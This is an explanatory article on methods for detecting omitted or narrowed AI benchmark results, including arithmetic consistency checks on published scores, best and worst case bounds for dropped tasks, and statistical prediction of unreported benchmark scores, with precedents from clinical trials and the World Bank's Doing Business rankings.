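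These calculations are rough. If some developers did omit AIME 2025 to hide bad results, the rate of innocent absences is below 53.2% and the factor is larger. On the other hand, Baack and colleagues looked only at announcements, so a benchmark missing from their data may appear in the model's system card. Their data also cover image, audio and video models, to which many benchmarks don't apply, and more than a quarter of the benchmarks came out during 2025, too late for some of the releases. Absences aren't harmless just because they are common. Baack and colleagues argue that developers choose benchmarks largely to tell a story of progress.

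Common practice can also deteriorate. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models, and found that reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time. In interviews, developers said that their organisations often gave such disclosures low priority unless they helped sell a product or satisfied a regulator. If most developers stop publishing bias tests, a new report without one looks normal, so a checker who relies on common practice can't detect narrowing across the whole industry. An inventory based on older documents would still include the test.

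Several absences that are each weak evidence can add up to stronger evidence, particularly if they all concern the same kind of risk. But we can't simply multiply the factors, because one decision to publish a shorter report could explain all the absences.

### A precedent from clinical trials

Medical researchers have already applied this kind of procedure to a large set of reports. Before a clinical trial begins, researchers are supposed to specify in a public registry the outcomes they will measure, such as survival after a year. Otherwise they could measure many things and report whichever turned out well. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, guidelines under which authors should report every pre-specified outcome and explain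 any change made after the trial began.

For each trial, the team looked for a protocol (the detailed plan) dated before the start, or a later one with a change log that revealed the original outcomes. If neither existed, they used the last archived registry entry from before the trial began. One researcher listed the outcomes and searched the paper and its appendices for them, a second checked the work, and a senior clinician repeated the extraction. If the authors had declared a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported. Assessing each trial took one to seven hours.

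The trials had 97 primary outcomes, the main measures of whether a treatment works. Authors reported 76% of these correctly, demoted 4% to secondary outcomes and left out the remaining 20%. They reported only 55% of the 818 secondary outcomes. They also added 365 new outcomes without saying they were new, an average of 5.4 per trial.

Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had discrepancies that called for a correction. This figure includes minor omissions and undeclared additions, and only 13 trials left out a primary outcome entirely. Goldacre and colleagues deliberately did not judge whether any discrepancy affected a trial's conclusions. They know of two errors among the 756 discrepancies they recorded. In both cases, the trial's authors had reported the outcome in different words and the team missed it. The team learned of these errors from feedback, so there may be others.

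The team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* posted every letter they received online, and *The Lancet* printed 80%, after an average delay of 150 days.

Some editors' defences could easily come from an AI developer:

- **Lack of space.** Two journals said they had no room for every outcome. This is hard to reconcile with the 5.4 undeclared additions per trial.
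- **Readers can check for themselves.** The *New England Journal* said that any interested reader could compare the documents. But that takes hours, and only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol from before the start.
- **Plans can be wrong.** Editors at *Annals* wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". That may be true, but the team accepted any change that the authors had declared.
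- **No commitment.** The *New England Journal* said it had never required authors to follow CONSORT, although it was on the list of endorsing journals. A checker should therefore confirm that a developer made a commitment itself, and not rely on a third party's list.

The *New England Journal* also disputed some of the findings. In one case, it insisted that a paper had reported a supposedly missing outcome. The paper gave a result for the fourth week of treatment, but the plan specified a result four weeks after treatment ended. Similar confusion can arise with AI benchmarks, because a score from one attempt and a score from the best of ten may appear under the same name.

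In a companion paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed replies from 20 of the research teams. Some researchers appealed to protocols that the public couldn't see. In one trial, the outcomes registered in February 2015 differed from those registered in July, and both differed from those in the June protocol. If a developer's framework, blog posts and earlier reports list different tests, the developer can probably find one of these documents that matches whatever it publishes. The checker should record such conflicts and, as the COMPare team did, use the latest version from before the work began.

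The 87% figure is weak evidence of how often AI developers omit results, because they don't have a comparable registry or set of rules. But the project shows how hard it can be to get a correction published even when the baseline is strong.

### Recomputing results under constant criteria

If an earlier report gives a separate result for each criterion, a checker can estimate how much of an apparent improvement comes from a change in criteria. Suppose a developer's old model averaged 62 on ten tests, and its new model averages 70 on the eight tests that remain. The apparent improvement is 8 points. If the old model averaged 68 on those eight tests, the improvement under constant criteria is only 2 points, and the other 6 come from dropping two tests. This comparison doesn't show whether the new model would have done better or worse than the old one on the dropped tests.

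The best-known dispute over such a recomputation comes from economics. The World Bank's Doing Business report ranked about 190 countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Chile's published rank fell 21 places between the data collected in 2013 and the data collected in 2017, while the Bank revised many of its indicators. Most of these revisions added or redefined criteria instead of removing them, but the recomputation works the same way. According to CENFA, a secondary source, Chile's rank for paying taxes fell from 33rd to 120th after the country scored badly on a newly introduced index.

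Romer, the Bank's chief economist, questioned the ranking in a newspaper interview in early 2018 and then recalculated it. In *Doing Business*, he decided in advance to use every underlying variable available for all five years and no others. Under these constant criteria, Chile fell by only 5 places, which suggests that the changes to the indicators accounted for roughly 16 of the 21. That estimate is imprecise because Romer's fixed set of variables doesn't reproduce the published ranking for any year. He also warned that other ways of holding the criteria constant would give different ranks. A difference of a few places means little, since Chile rose slightly in the published ranking between the last two years and fell in his, even though both used a fixed method over that period.

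Sandefur and Wadhwa, in *Chart of the Week #3*, made a similar calculation for 2006 to 2018 and also held the set of countries constant. They had to recover the older rankings from PDFs because the Bank's website no longer included them in its historical data. They confirmed that changes in method had moved Chile's rank a long way, but found much smaller gaps for most other countries. Chile's larger gap does not by itself show that someone targeted the country. Any change in method will affect some countries more than others, and people noticed Chile because its rank had moved so much.

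The Bank's reply, the World Bank's *Wrong criticisms of Doing Business*, by Shanta Devarajan, made three main points:

- The changes followed an external review in 2013 and extensive consultation. If so, the Bank had a stated reason for them, but that doesn't affect the calculation.
- The Bank discouraged comparisons of rankings before and after the changes, since they would be "comparing apples with oranges". This is a good argument for publishing a constant series as well, because politicians and journalists follow changes in rank anyway.
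- Some of the old data no longer exist. For example, the Bank had stopped measuring how many documents traders needed at the border. This is a real limitation, and Sandefur and Wadhwa had to make assumptions to fill such gaps. Romer avoided the problem by using only variables available throughout, at the cost of measuring something narrower.

Part of Chile's decline was probably real. In Mother Jones' *Lopez-Claros Replies to Charges of Gaming World Bank Rankings* (2018), the former head of the project conceded that the new methods had contributed to the decline but denied that they targeted Chile. He pointed out that Chile had introduced 2 reforms over four editions of the report, compared with 8 in Mexico and 6 in Colombia. That slower pace of reform is consistent with the 5-place fall that Romer found.

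In an external audit, *On the Integrity of the “Ease of Doing Business” Indicators*, Morck and Shou (2018) then traced the results for Chile and twelve other economies back to the original surveys for the 2015 to 2017 editions, and found no manipulation. They considered each major methodology change economically justified, but concluded that frequent changes had moved scores for reasons unrelated to business conditions. The Bank later reported irregularities in the data for the 2018 and 2020 editions, which the audit had not covered, and discontinued the ranking in 2021. Recomputing the scores under constant criteria wouldn't have revealed altered data, because it uses the data as reported.

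Morck and Shou recommended that the Bank publish a second index using only components whose definitions had not changed. This would have been easy for some topics, such as registering property, where the Bank had measured time and cost the same way throughout. For access to credit, they found no clearly stable component. They also suggested creating separate indicators for new concerns instead of adding them to old ones. The Bank already recalculated one earlier year whenever it changed a method, which Morck and Shou considered helpful but inadequate for longer comparisons. A benchmark maintainer could follow the same advice by keeping the old score alongside the new one.

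### Claims limited to what the developer reports

Sometimes the wording of a claim limits it to the criteria in the report. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic claimed a large lead for Mythos 5.1 over Claude Opus 5 in "almost all cyber evaluations we report in this system card". A reader can check this claim against the card, but it doesn't cover any evaluation that the card leaves out. The preceding sentence in the card makes a broader claim, that both new models match or exceed an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, across Anthropic's "internal evaluation suite". Outsiders can't check that claim without knowing what is in the suite.

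A claim about reported evaluations can remain true no matter how many results a developer omits. If a model beat its predecessor on 12 tests and lost on 8, a developer that published only the 12 wins could truthfully say that the model won on every evaluation the developer reported.

This is not evidence that Anthropic omitted anything. The phrase would be just as accurate if the card contained every cyber evaluation the company had run, and "almost all" means there were exceptions among the published results. Similarly, Anthropic said in the card for Claude Sonnet 5 that it would "report four different cyber evaluations in more depth", which leaves open whether there were others. Either phrase is a reason to check the inventory for tests that earlier cards included, but only that comparison could show an omission.

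### Tools that display gaps

Several public tools can save a checker some of the work. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest, which combines about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The tool matches different names for the same model or benchmark, then records each score's benchmark family, composite index (if any), benchmark, subset of items and scoring rule. This makes it easier to notice when two scores called "MATH" cover different questions.

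A checker will also often lack a second source, since only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs. In 96.5% of cases, the published record lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce the score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 51.9% of groups, so published scores often differ even without narrowing.

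Evaluation Cards shows which results exist, but not which ones a developer should have reported. Reuel, Chim and their co-authors deliberately left out information such as commitments made before a test, which they expect other systems to record. An empty cell may therefore mean that a developer broke a commitment, or that nobody had a reason to run that benchmark on that model.

Smaller tools focus on documents. Free Systems' *Model Cards* presents 28 models from nine developers as trading cards, so readers can compare disclosures and see what changes between generations. The cards help readers quickly find gaps worth investigating, but they are too short to serve as the inventory itself.

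Other services monitor web pages for edits. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) describes a change detected on 2 September 2026 to the page for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card. The page had lost two links to older blog posts and gained a link to a newer one, while the safety disclosures were unchanged. Many edits will be this trivial, so someone still has to read them. The main benefit is a dated record of what changed, which is hard to reconstruct later.

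### Using language models to find missing text

Asking a language model to compare two long reports is an obvious shortcut, but models have been surprisingly bad at noticing omissions. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about 10% of its elements removed, and asked them to list what was missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code. The score, called F1, combines precision $P$ (the share of listed lines that really were missing) with recall $R$ (the share of missing lines that the model listed):

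$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average, 71.2%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 69.6%. No model scored above 40% on the code changes, which most resemble edits to a benchmark's repository. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines instead of removing them, the three models they tested did much better, scoring at least 86.2% on code. However, the added lines came from a Harry Potter dataset, so they stood out far more than a new rubric item would.

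Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that isolated gaps interrupt a model's output more often than long ones. The scoring probably contributes too, since one false alarm reduces precision more when there are few real omissions. Either way, this is a problem for checkers, who may be looking for a single deleted criterion among hundreds.

Marking each gap with a placeholder improved performance by an average of 35.7%. Fu and colleagues think this is because the attention mechanism in these models has nothing to focus on where text is missing. A checker can't expect a developer to mark omissions, but the inventory can serve a similar purpose. For each row, the checker can ask a model to quote the passage in the new report that covers that criterion, rather than asking it what is missing. If the model can't find a passage, a person can look for that particular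 criterion.

The tested models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do considerably better. A checker can test a current model by deleting a few criteria from a copy of the report and counting how many of the deletions it notices. If both versions of a text file are available, an ordinary file-comparison program will list every deleted line without using a language model.

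## Checking reported numbers against the stated test

A checker who knows how many items a test should contain can use the published score as evidence, because some scores are impossible for a test of that size. A calculator is enough to find them.

### Which scores are possible

If a model gets each of $n$ items either right or wrong, one run can only produce a multiple of $100/n$ percent. A 40-item test allows 72.5% and 75%, for example, but not 74%. To check a reported score:

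1. Write the score as a fraction and multiply it by the number of items.
2. Take the whole numbers just below and just above the result.
3. Divide each by the number of items, and round to as many decimals as the report uses.
4. If neither matches the reported score, the score is off the grid.

If no whole number of correct answers on the stated test could produce the reported score, the evaluator has usually used a different number of items, averaged several runs, given partial credit or made a mistake, but the arithmetic can't show which.

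An on-grid score is weaker evidence, because a wrong number can fall on the grid by chance. For a 500-item test, about half of all one-decimal percentages between 0 and 100 are possible scores, but only about 5% of two-decimal percentages are, so the extra decimal makes the check much stronger.

SWE-bench Verified is a coding benchmark that tests a model's fixes for 500 real problems from public Python projects. In September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed the top three models at 97.00%, 96.40% and 96.20%, which are exactly 485, 482 and 481 tasks out of 500. If the evaluators had dropped 23 tasks, a single run on the remaining 477 could have scored 96.86% or 97.06%, but not 97.00%.

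The check also catches small slips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, explains on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its systems. To show that this matters little, it says GPT-5 Mini's score on SWE-bench's public leaderboard would be 59.8% without those tasks, compared with 59.9% with all of them. But a single run on the leaderboard's 500 tasks could score 59.8% or 60.0%, not 59.9%, and a run on the remaining 484 could score 59.7% or 59.9%, not 59.8%. Both published figures fit if they are swapped, as 299 out of 500 and 290 out of 484. Epoch AI probably reversed them by accident, which doesn't affect its point.

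### The GRIM test

Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, used this arithmetic to check psychology papers. GRIM stands for "Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means". In their opening example, an invented paper reports that 28 people rated a statement from 1 to 7, with an average of 5.19. The ratings are whole numbers, so their total must also be a whole number. A total of 145 gives an average of 5.18 and a total of 146 gives 5.21, so 5.19 is impossible.

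If each person's score is itself an average of $L$ questions, the $N$ participants count as $N \times L$. With $D$ decimals, some values are impossible whenever

$$N \times L < 10^D$$

The check works on averages reported to two decimals when the sample is below 100. A percentage with one decimal is equivalent to a fraction with three, so the check works on tests of up to 1,000 items, which includes many AI benchmarks.

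Brown and Heathers could test 71 of the 260 articles they looked at in leading journals. Of these, 36 contained at least one impossible number, and 16 had substantial problems. They requested data for the 21 most serious cases and received data or enough details to check nine. All nine contained reporting errors, but in one, Brown and Heathers had misread a correctly reported scale as inconsistent, and the real errors were elsewhere.

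Some of these errors resembled a silently reduced test set. One team had removed several participants from its analysis but still included them in the reported sample size. Another had excluded five more people from one group than its article stated. Other authors had selected the wrong spreadsheet cells or copied numbers incorrectly. So an impossible number in these articles was a good sign of an error but didn't reliably show what had caused it. We can't tell how common errors were in articles with larger samples, since the method didn't apply to them.

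The test gets weaker as the sample approaches the limit. With 75 participants, a mistyped average has a 75% chance of passing, though six would all pass only 18% of the time. Rounding can also cause false alarms when a value ends in exactly 5, because some software rounds up and some rounds to the nearest even digit. Brown and Heathers accepted either result. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, stresses that the test requires whole-number data and a known sample size. The R package scrutiny, described in *GRIM*, automates the check for averages and percentages.

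### OpenAI's 477 tasks

OpenAI's SWE-bench Verified result for GPT-5 is a useful historical case because the company disclosed which tasks it left out. *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports a score of 74.9%. In a footnote, OpenAI says it omitted 23 of the 500 tasks because they could not run on its infrastructure, and lists all 23 by name.

Without the footnote, a reader who tried the grid check would have noticed that a single run on 500 tasks can't score 74.9%, since 374 solved tasks give 74.8% and 375 give 75.0%. A single run on the 477 tasks disclosed in the footnote can't produce that score either, because 357 solved tasks give 74.8% and 358 give 75.1%. SWE-bench Verified gives no partial credit, and truncating the percentages instead of rounding them wouldn't produce 74.9%.

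The most likely explanation is that OpenAI averaged several runs. Its table gives scores for seven models. Only two of those scores (54.7% for GPT-5 nano and 68.1% for o4-mini) are possible for a single run on 477 tasks, and only three are possible for a single run on 500. A typing error might explain one impossible score, but not this many. Averaging just two runs on 477 tasks could produce all seven. OpenAI doesn't state in the announcement how many runs it used, so this is an inference. A single run on 478 tasks could also give 74.9%, but OpenAI said in its main GPT-5 announcement that it always used the same 477.

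Averaging also hides the denominator. The average of two runs on 500 tasks can equal any percentage with one decimal, so the check can't rule out any such score. If OpenAI had published the averages without the footnote, the check would have suggested that the description was incomplete, but it couldn't have revealed that 23 tasks were missing.

The same check can also flag results that cover every task. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) reports 74.5% "out of the full 500 problems". That would be 372.5 tasks, so Anthropic probably averaged its runs too. A score that doesn't match a whole number of tasks is therefore a reason to check how many runs there were before looking for missing tasks.

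### Best and worst cases

If a developer discloses how many items it dropped, a checker can put limits on the full score in the same way as for a shortened rubric. For a model that scored $s$, as a fraction, on $m$ of $N$ tasks, counting the missing tasks first as all failed and then as all passed gives

$$\frac{sm}{N} \;\leq\; \text{full score} \;\leq\; \frac{sm + (N - m)}{N}$$

GPT-5 solved an average of about 357.3 of the 477 tasks. Its score on all 500 tasks would therefore be between about 71.5% (357.3/500) and 76.1% (380.3/500). This range would be 4.6 percentage points wide for any model because 4.6% of the tasks are missing.

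OpenAI's earlier announcement, *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, omitted the same 23 tasks but included the lower limit: GPT-4.1's score of 54.6% would fall to 52.1% if they all counted as failures. The GPT-5 announcement didn't include this calculation. Epoch AI similarly calculates that its own 16 exclusions could change a score by at most 3.2 points, but adds that models had solved 11 of the 16 at least once, so the real effect should be much smaller.

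These ranges show which comparisons would hold on the full benchmark. The two Claude models need no range because Anthropic tested them on all 500 tasks. Claude Opus 4's score comes from InfoQ's *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4.1 Improves Refactoring and Safety, Scores 74.5% SWE-bench Verified* (2025).

| GPT-5 (71.5–76.1%) compared with | Published score | Score on all 500 tasks | Is GPT-5's lead certain? |
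|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 69.1% | 65.9–70.5% | Yes |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.0% | 67.7–72.3% | No, but very likely |
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 72.5% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.5% | 74.5% | No |

GPT-5 stays ahead of o3 even if it fails all 23 missing tasks and o3 solves all of them. When two models take the same 477 tasks, any lead above 23/477, or 4.8 points, holds whatever the results on the missing 23. GPT-5's lead over GPT-5 mini is 3.9 points, so it is not guaranteed. But to overturn it, GPT-5 mini would have to solve about 19 more of the 23 tasks than GPT-5, which is hard to believe given that it did worse on the other 477.

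The comparison with Claude Opus 4.1 is much less secure. GPT-5 would need to solve more than about 15 of the 23 missing tasks (66%) to score higher. It solved 75% of the others, so it would stay ahead if the missing tasks were of ordinary difficulty, but not if they were much harder. A reader who saw only the headline scores, 74.9% for GPT-5 and 74.5% for Opus 4.1, could not have known that the ranking depended on the missing tasks. Anthropic did warn its own readers that OpenAI's scores came from a subset of 477 tasks.

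OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex*, published in September 2025, says that the company had fixed the problem with its infrastructure and now reported results on all 500 tasks. Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT‑5-Codex, a new GPT-5 model optimized for agentic coding* gives GPT-5's new score as 72.8%, which is inside the range and 1.7 points below Claude Opus 4.1.

If GPT-5 did equally well on the original 477 tasks both times, the new score implies that it solved about 7 of the 23 excluded tasks, or 29%, which would make them unusually hard. However, a change of one percentage point in its score on the 477 tasks, up or down, would move this estimate to about 2 or 11.5 tasks, and OpenAI may have changed its prompt or tools between the two announcements. The drop therefore suggests that the exclusion raised the original score, but not precisely by how much.

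The best and worst cases are deliberately extreme. Statistical predictions of the missing results can give a narrower range, but they require assumptions about how those results relate to the published ones. Calculating the best and worst cases also requires the number of missing items, so if a developer hides that number, the checker has to recover it some other way.

### Recovering the number of items from a standard error

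Some reports include a standard error, which describes how much a score would typically vary if the evaluator drew a new sample of similar items. For independent items that are either right or wrong, a score of $p$ on $n$ items has

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \frac{p(1-p)}{SE^2}$$

If a developer reports a score of 74.9% with a standard error of 1.99 points, the number of items $n$ is 0.749 × 0.251 / 0.0199², or about 475. Because the standard error is rounded, $n$ could be anywhere from about 472 to 477. That rules out 500 items, which would have given a standard error of 1.94 points. If the report gives a 95% confidence interval instead, the standard error is usually half the interval's width divided by 1.96.

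Rounding matters here because a small relative error in the standard error produces about twice that relative error in the inferred $n$. A standard error published as 2.0 points could come from between 447 and 494 items. That range rules out 500 items, but it can't distinguish OpenAI's 477 tasks from Epoch AI's 484.

The formula also fails when the items aren't independent. If a benchmark asks several questions about each document, a careful evaluator will calculate a clustered standard error, because a model that misunderstands a document may miss all its questions. Suppose clustering makes the standard error 1.5 times larger. The item count recovered from the formula is then too small by a factor of 2.25, so a complete 500-item test appears to have only 222 items. A checker who didn't know about the clustering would wrongly conclude that more than half the test was missing.

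Repeated runs usually cause the opposite error. If an evaluator runs 500 tasks four times and treats the results as 2,000 independent answers, the formula returns 2,000. The evaluator could drop 100 tasks and run the other 400 five times, and the formula would still return 2,000. Some reports give the spread between whole runs, which reflects the model's randomness and can't be used to recover the number of items. So before using the formula, the checker needs to know how the evaluator calculated the standard error.

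*GRIMMER*, from scrutiny, describes an extension of GRIM that tests whether a reported standard deviation is possible given the average and sample size. For right-or-wrong items, the standard deviation of the individual results is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a score of 74.9% should have a standard deviation of about 0.43. A very different figure suggests partial credit, averaged runs or a mistake.

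### Recomputing a combined score

If a report lists the component scores and weights behind a combined score, a checker can recalculate it. Suppose a suite gives equal weight to four benchmarks, on which a model scored 82, 74, 66 and 58. The average should be 70. If the developer reports 74, it may have left out the last benchmark, because the first three average 74.

Rounding can explain only a small discrepancy. If the parts and the total are all reported to one decimal place, the recomputed score should be within 0.1 points of the published one, provided the weights are exact and positive. A larger gap means the evaluator used different weights, different parts or a different method.

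A mismatch may simply mean that the evaluator averaged over items instead of benchmarks. If a model scores 90% on a benchmark of 100 items and 60% on another of 300, the average of the two scores is 75%, but the model got 67.5% of all the items right. A suite may also rescale its scores before averaging them, as some leaderboards do, in which case the average of the raw scores won't match the published one.

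In a large suite, finding a set of benchmarks whose average matches the reported score is only weak evidence that the score came from that set. A twelve-benchmark suite has roughly 4,000 subsets, but their averages may take only a few hundred different values when rounded to one decimal, so many subsets will match almost any plausible score. Removing one benchmark at a time gives only twelve candidates, so a match is stronger evidence, although it can still be a coincidence.

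If a score is published as both an amount and a percentage, readers can calculate the denominator. The GPT-4.1 announcement reports scores both ways for SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance coding jobs that measures how much money a model's work would have earned. On one subset, GPT-4.1 earned \$34,000, or 14.4%, which implies a total of about \$236,000. GPT-4o earned \$29,000, or 12.4%, which fits the same total. The table also lists \$29,000 for o1, but as 9.7%, which implies a total of about \$299,000. OpenAI may have mistyped one of the figures or scored o1 on a different set of jobs, but readers can't tell from the table alone.

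A mistake is quite plausible, because the same announcement contains another. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4.5 on SWE-bench Verified by 26.6 points, but its own table gives the scores as 54.6% and 38.0%, a difference of 16.6 points. Checkers should expect errors like this. The best next step is usually to ask the developer for the number of items, the number of runs and the unrounded results, since an honest evaluator can provide them quickly.

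| Check | What it needs | What it can show | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid check or GRIM | A score and the stated number of items | That one run on that many right-or-wrong items couldn't produce the score | Averaged runs, partial credit, too few decimals or unusual rounding |
| Best and worst cases | A score, the number of items used and the full number | The range of possible full scores, and which leads are certain | Unknown number of missing items, or scores without fixed limits |
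| Recovery of $n$ | A score and its standard error | The approximate number of independent items | Rounded or clustered standard errors, or repeated runs |
| Recomputing a combined score | All the parts, their weights and the averaging method | That the published total doesn't follow from the published parts | Unpublished weights, rescaled scores or too many possible subsets |
| Amount divided by percentage | The same result in both forms | The denominator, and whether it is the same for every model | Heavy rounding or typing errors |

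## Estimating the benchmark results that were left out

Calculating the best and worst cases works well when a developer drops a few items from a test. But if the developer leaves out a whole benchmark, the missing score could be anything from 0 to 100, which is too wide a range to be useful. A checker can narrow the range because benchmark scores are correlated. For example, models that do well at competition mathematics usually do well at coding too, so a checker can use a published mathematics score to help estimate a missing coding score.

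### Predicting a score by hand

Suppose three older models have scores on three benchmarks, and a new model, D, has scores on only two:

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Average of A, B and C | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| D | 74 | 76 | Not published |

Model A is below average by 10 points on knowledge, 20 on mathematics and 15 on coding. B is exactly average, and C is above average by the same amounts. Each of the nine deviations from the averages therefore equals $u \times v$, where $u$ is the model's ability (−1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C) and $v$ is the benchmark's step size (10 for knowledge, 20 for mathematics and 15 for coding). A pattern formed by multiplying one number per model by one number per benchmark is called rank-one.

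D is 14 points above average on knowledge and 26 above on mathematics. No single ability fits both exactly, so we choose the one with the smallest squared error. If $d_b$ is D's deviation on benchmark $b$, that ability is

$$u_D = \frac{\sum_b v_b d_b}{\sum_b v_b^2} = \frac{10 \times 14 + 20 \times 26}{10^2 + 20^2} = 1.32$$

and the predicted coding score is 55 + 15 × 1.32 = 74.8.

In a real score matrix, the step sizes are unknown and many cells are empty. Alternating least squares starts with a guess at the step sizes and uses the formula above to calculate each model's ability from its available scores. It then holds the abilities fixed, recalculates the step sizes in the same way, and repeats both steps until the values barely change.

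### How BenchPress works

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) apply this idea to frontier models in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They designed their method, BenchPress, to save the cost of running evaluations, but a checker can also use it to estimate results that a developer didn't publish.

They collected scores from release announcements, system cards, technical reports and leaderboards in May 2026. After merging near-duplicates, they kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with scores for at least 8 models. This left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 2,604 of the 11,172 cells filled (23.3%). BenchPress then fills the empty cells in five steps:

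1. Convert each percentage $s$ to a logit, $\log\frac{s}{100-s}$. This stretches the ends of the scale, where a few points can mean a large difference in ability. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.20, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75.
2. Standardise each benchmark so that its known scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Describe the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as
$$\hat{x}_{mb} = \bar{x}_m + u_{m1}v_{b1} + u_{m2}v_{b2}$$
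where $\bar{x}_m$ is the model's average standardised score. (The full formula includes an offset for each benchmark, but step 2 has already set these to zero.)
4. Find the $u$ and $v$ values by alternating least squares, with a small penalty on large values to discourage overfitting. Repeat from several random starting points and average the results.
5. Reverse the first two steps to turn the predictions back into percentages.

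Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two factors because that number gave the smallest errors on scores they had hidden from the method. In a separate analysis, the first factor broadly tracked general capability. The second separated benchmarks about coding and long documents from those about web search and competition mathematics.

They also found that two factors explained over 90% of the variation in the parts of the table that had no gaps. This is weaker evidence because those parts were small. The part with the most benchmarks had 13 but covered only six models, and five factors are always enough to describe how six models deviate from their average.

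A much simpler predictor may do nearly as well. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, treats a model's standardised scores as a draw from a multivariate normal distribution. If $R$ holds the correlations between benchmarks, $A$ is the set of reported benchmarks and $j$ is a missing one, the prediction and its leftover variance are

$$\hat{z}_j = R_{jA}R_{AA}^{-1}z_A \qquad \sigma_j^2 = 1 - R_{jA}R_{AA}^{-1}R_{Aj}$$

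With one reported benchmark, the formula multiplies the model's standardized score by the correlation between the two benchmarks. If the correlation is 0.8 and a model is 1.5 standard deviations above average on the first benchmark, the formula predicts that it will be 1.2 standard deviations above average on the second, with a standard error of 0.6 standard deviations. In Smola's tests, low-rank matrix completion was not significantly better than this formula. But Smola called an earlier, smaller version of the BenchPress table "estimation-limited", because too few models shared scores to estimate the correlations well.

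### How accurate the predictions are

When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores, BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points, compared with about 10 points when using each benchmark's average as the prediction. On a larger table from August 2026, BenchPress's median error was 4.4 points.

They also looked for the five benchmarks that best predict the rest, and found a set with a median error of 3.93 points: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1. This figure is optimistic because they chose the five benchmarks using the same table they tested them on, and counted the five known scores as predictions with no error. They acknowledge both points and recommend repeating the search for any other table.

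The most relevant test for a checker covers 27 models, each predicted using only models released before it. With five of the new model's scores revealed, the median error was 4.83 points. With ten, it was 2.57, but the revealed scores again counted as perfect predictions. Grok 3 Beta had only 21 scores, so with ten revealed, its median error would be the smallest error among the 11 scores that were actually predicted. That may be why it was only 0.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had 79 scores, had a median error of 5.7 points with ten revealed.

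A median also doesn't show how large the worst errors are, so the prediction intervals matter more. To build them, Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained a second model to estimate how far off each prediction was likely to be, based on how much data supported it and whether alternative methods agreed. They then scaled these estimates so that 90% of the errors on other hidden scores fell inside the interval. The 90% intervals were about 27 points wide, or 13.5 points either side of the prediction.

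Predictions were worse for benchmarks that had few known scores or weren't closely correlated with another benchmark. In one experiment, 80% intervals were 32 points wide when only five other models had scores on the benchmark, and 23 points wide when 20 did. Many benchmarks are reported too rarely to predict at all, since most of those that developers highlight appear in only one developer's announcements.

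Safety and health results, whose absence would worry a reader most, may be especially hard to predict. For each benchmark, Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for the other benchmark that correlated with it most strongly. That correlation was lowest for a safety suite, at 0.62, and third lowest for HealthBench.

A language model can also estimate the missing scores. Given the scores of five similar models, GPT-5.5 had a median error of 4.70 points with the names hidden and 3.50 with them shown. It may have memorized some of the published results, so hiding the names is better for a checker who wants an independent prediction.

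### Checking a published claim

The check starts from the inventory of baseline criteria:

1. List the benchmarks that are absent from the new report, before making any predictions.
2. Build a score matrix from results published before the release, then add the scores that the developer reported for the new model.
3. Hide each reported score in turn, predict it from the others, and count how many fall inside their intervals. If far fewer than 90% do, the method doesn't suit this model.
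4. Predict each absent score, with its interval.
5. Recalculate the developer's claim with the predictions included, then with the low and high ends of the intervals.

Suppose a developer claims that its model beats a rival by an average of 1.5 points on eight benchmarks. The inventory contains two more, on which the rival scored 71 and 64. The checker predicts 66 and 62 for the new model, each with an interval of 13.5 points either side. The lead over all ten benchmarks is then

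$$\frac{8 \times 1.5 - 5 - 2}{10} = 0.5 \text{ points}$$

The new model could be anywhere from 2.2 points behind the rival, if both missing scores are at the low ends of their intervals, to 3.2 points ahead, if both are at the high ends. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the rival has about a one in three chance of really being ahead. Without any predictions, the new model could be anywhere from 12.3 points behind to 7.7 points ahead.

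So the published claim is probably true of the full set, but we can't rely on that. The two missing results matter, and someone should ask for them or run the benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take several days, so predictions are also useful for deciding which missing benchmark to run first.

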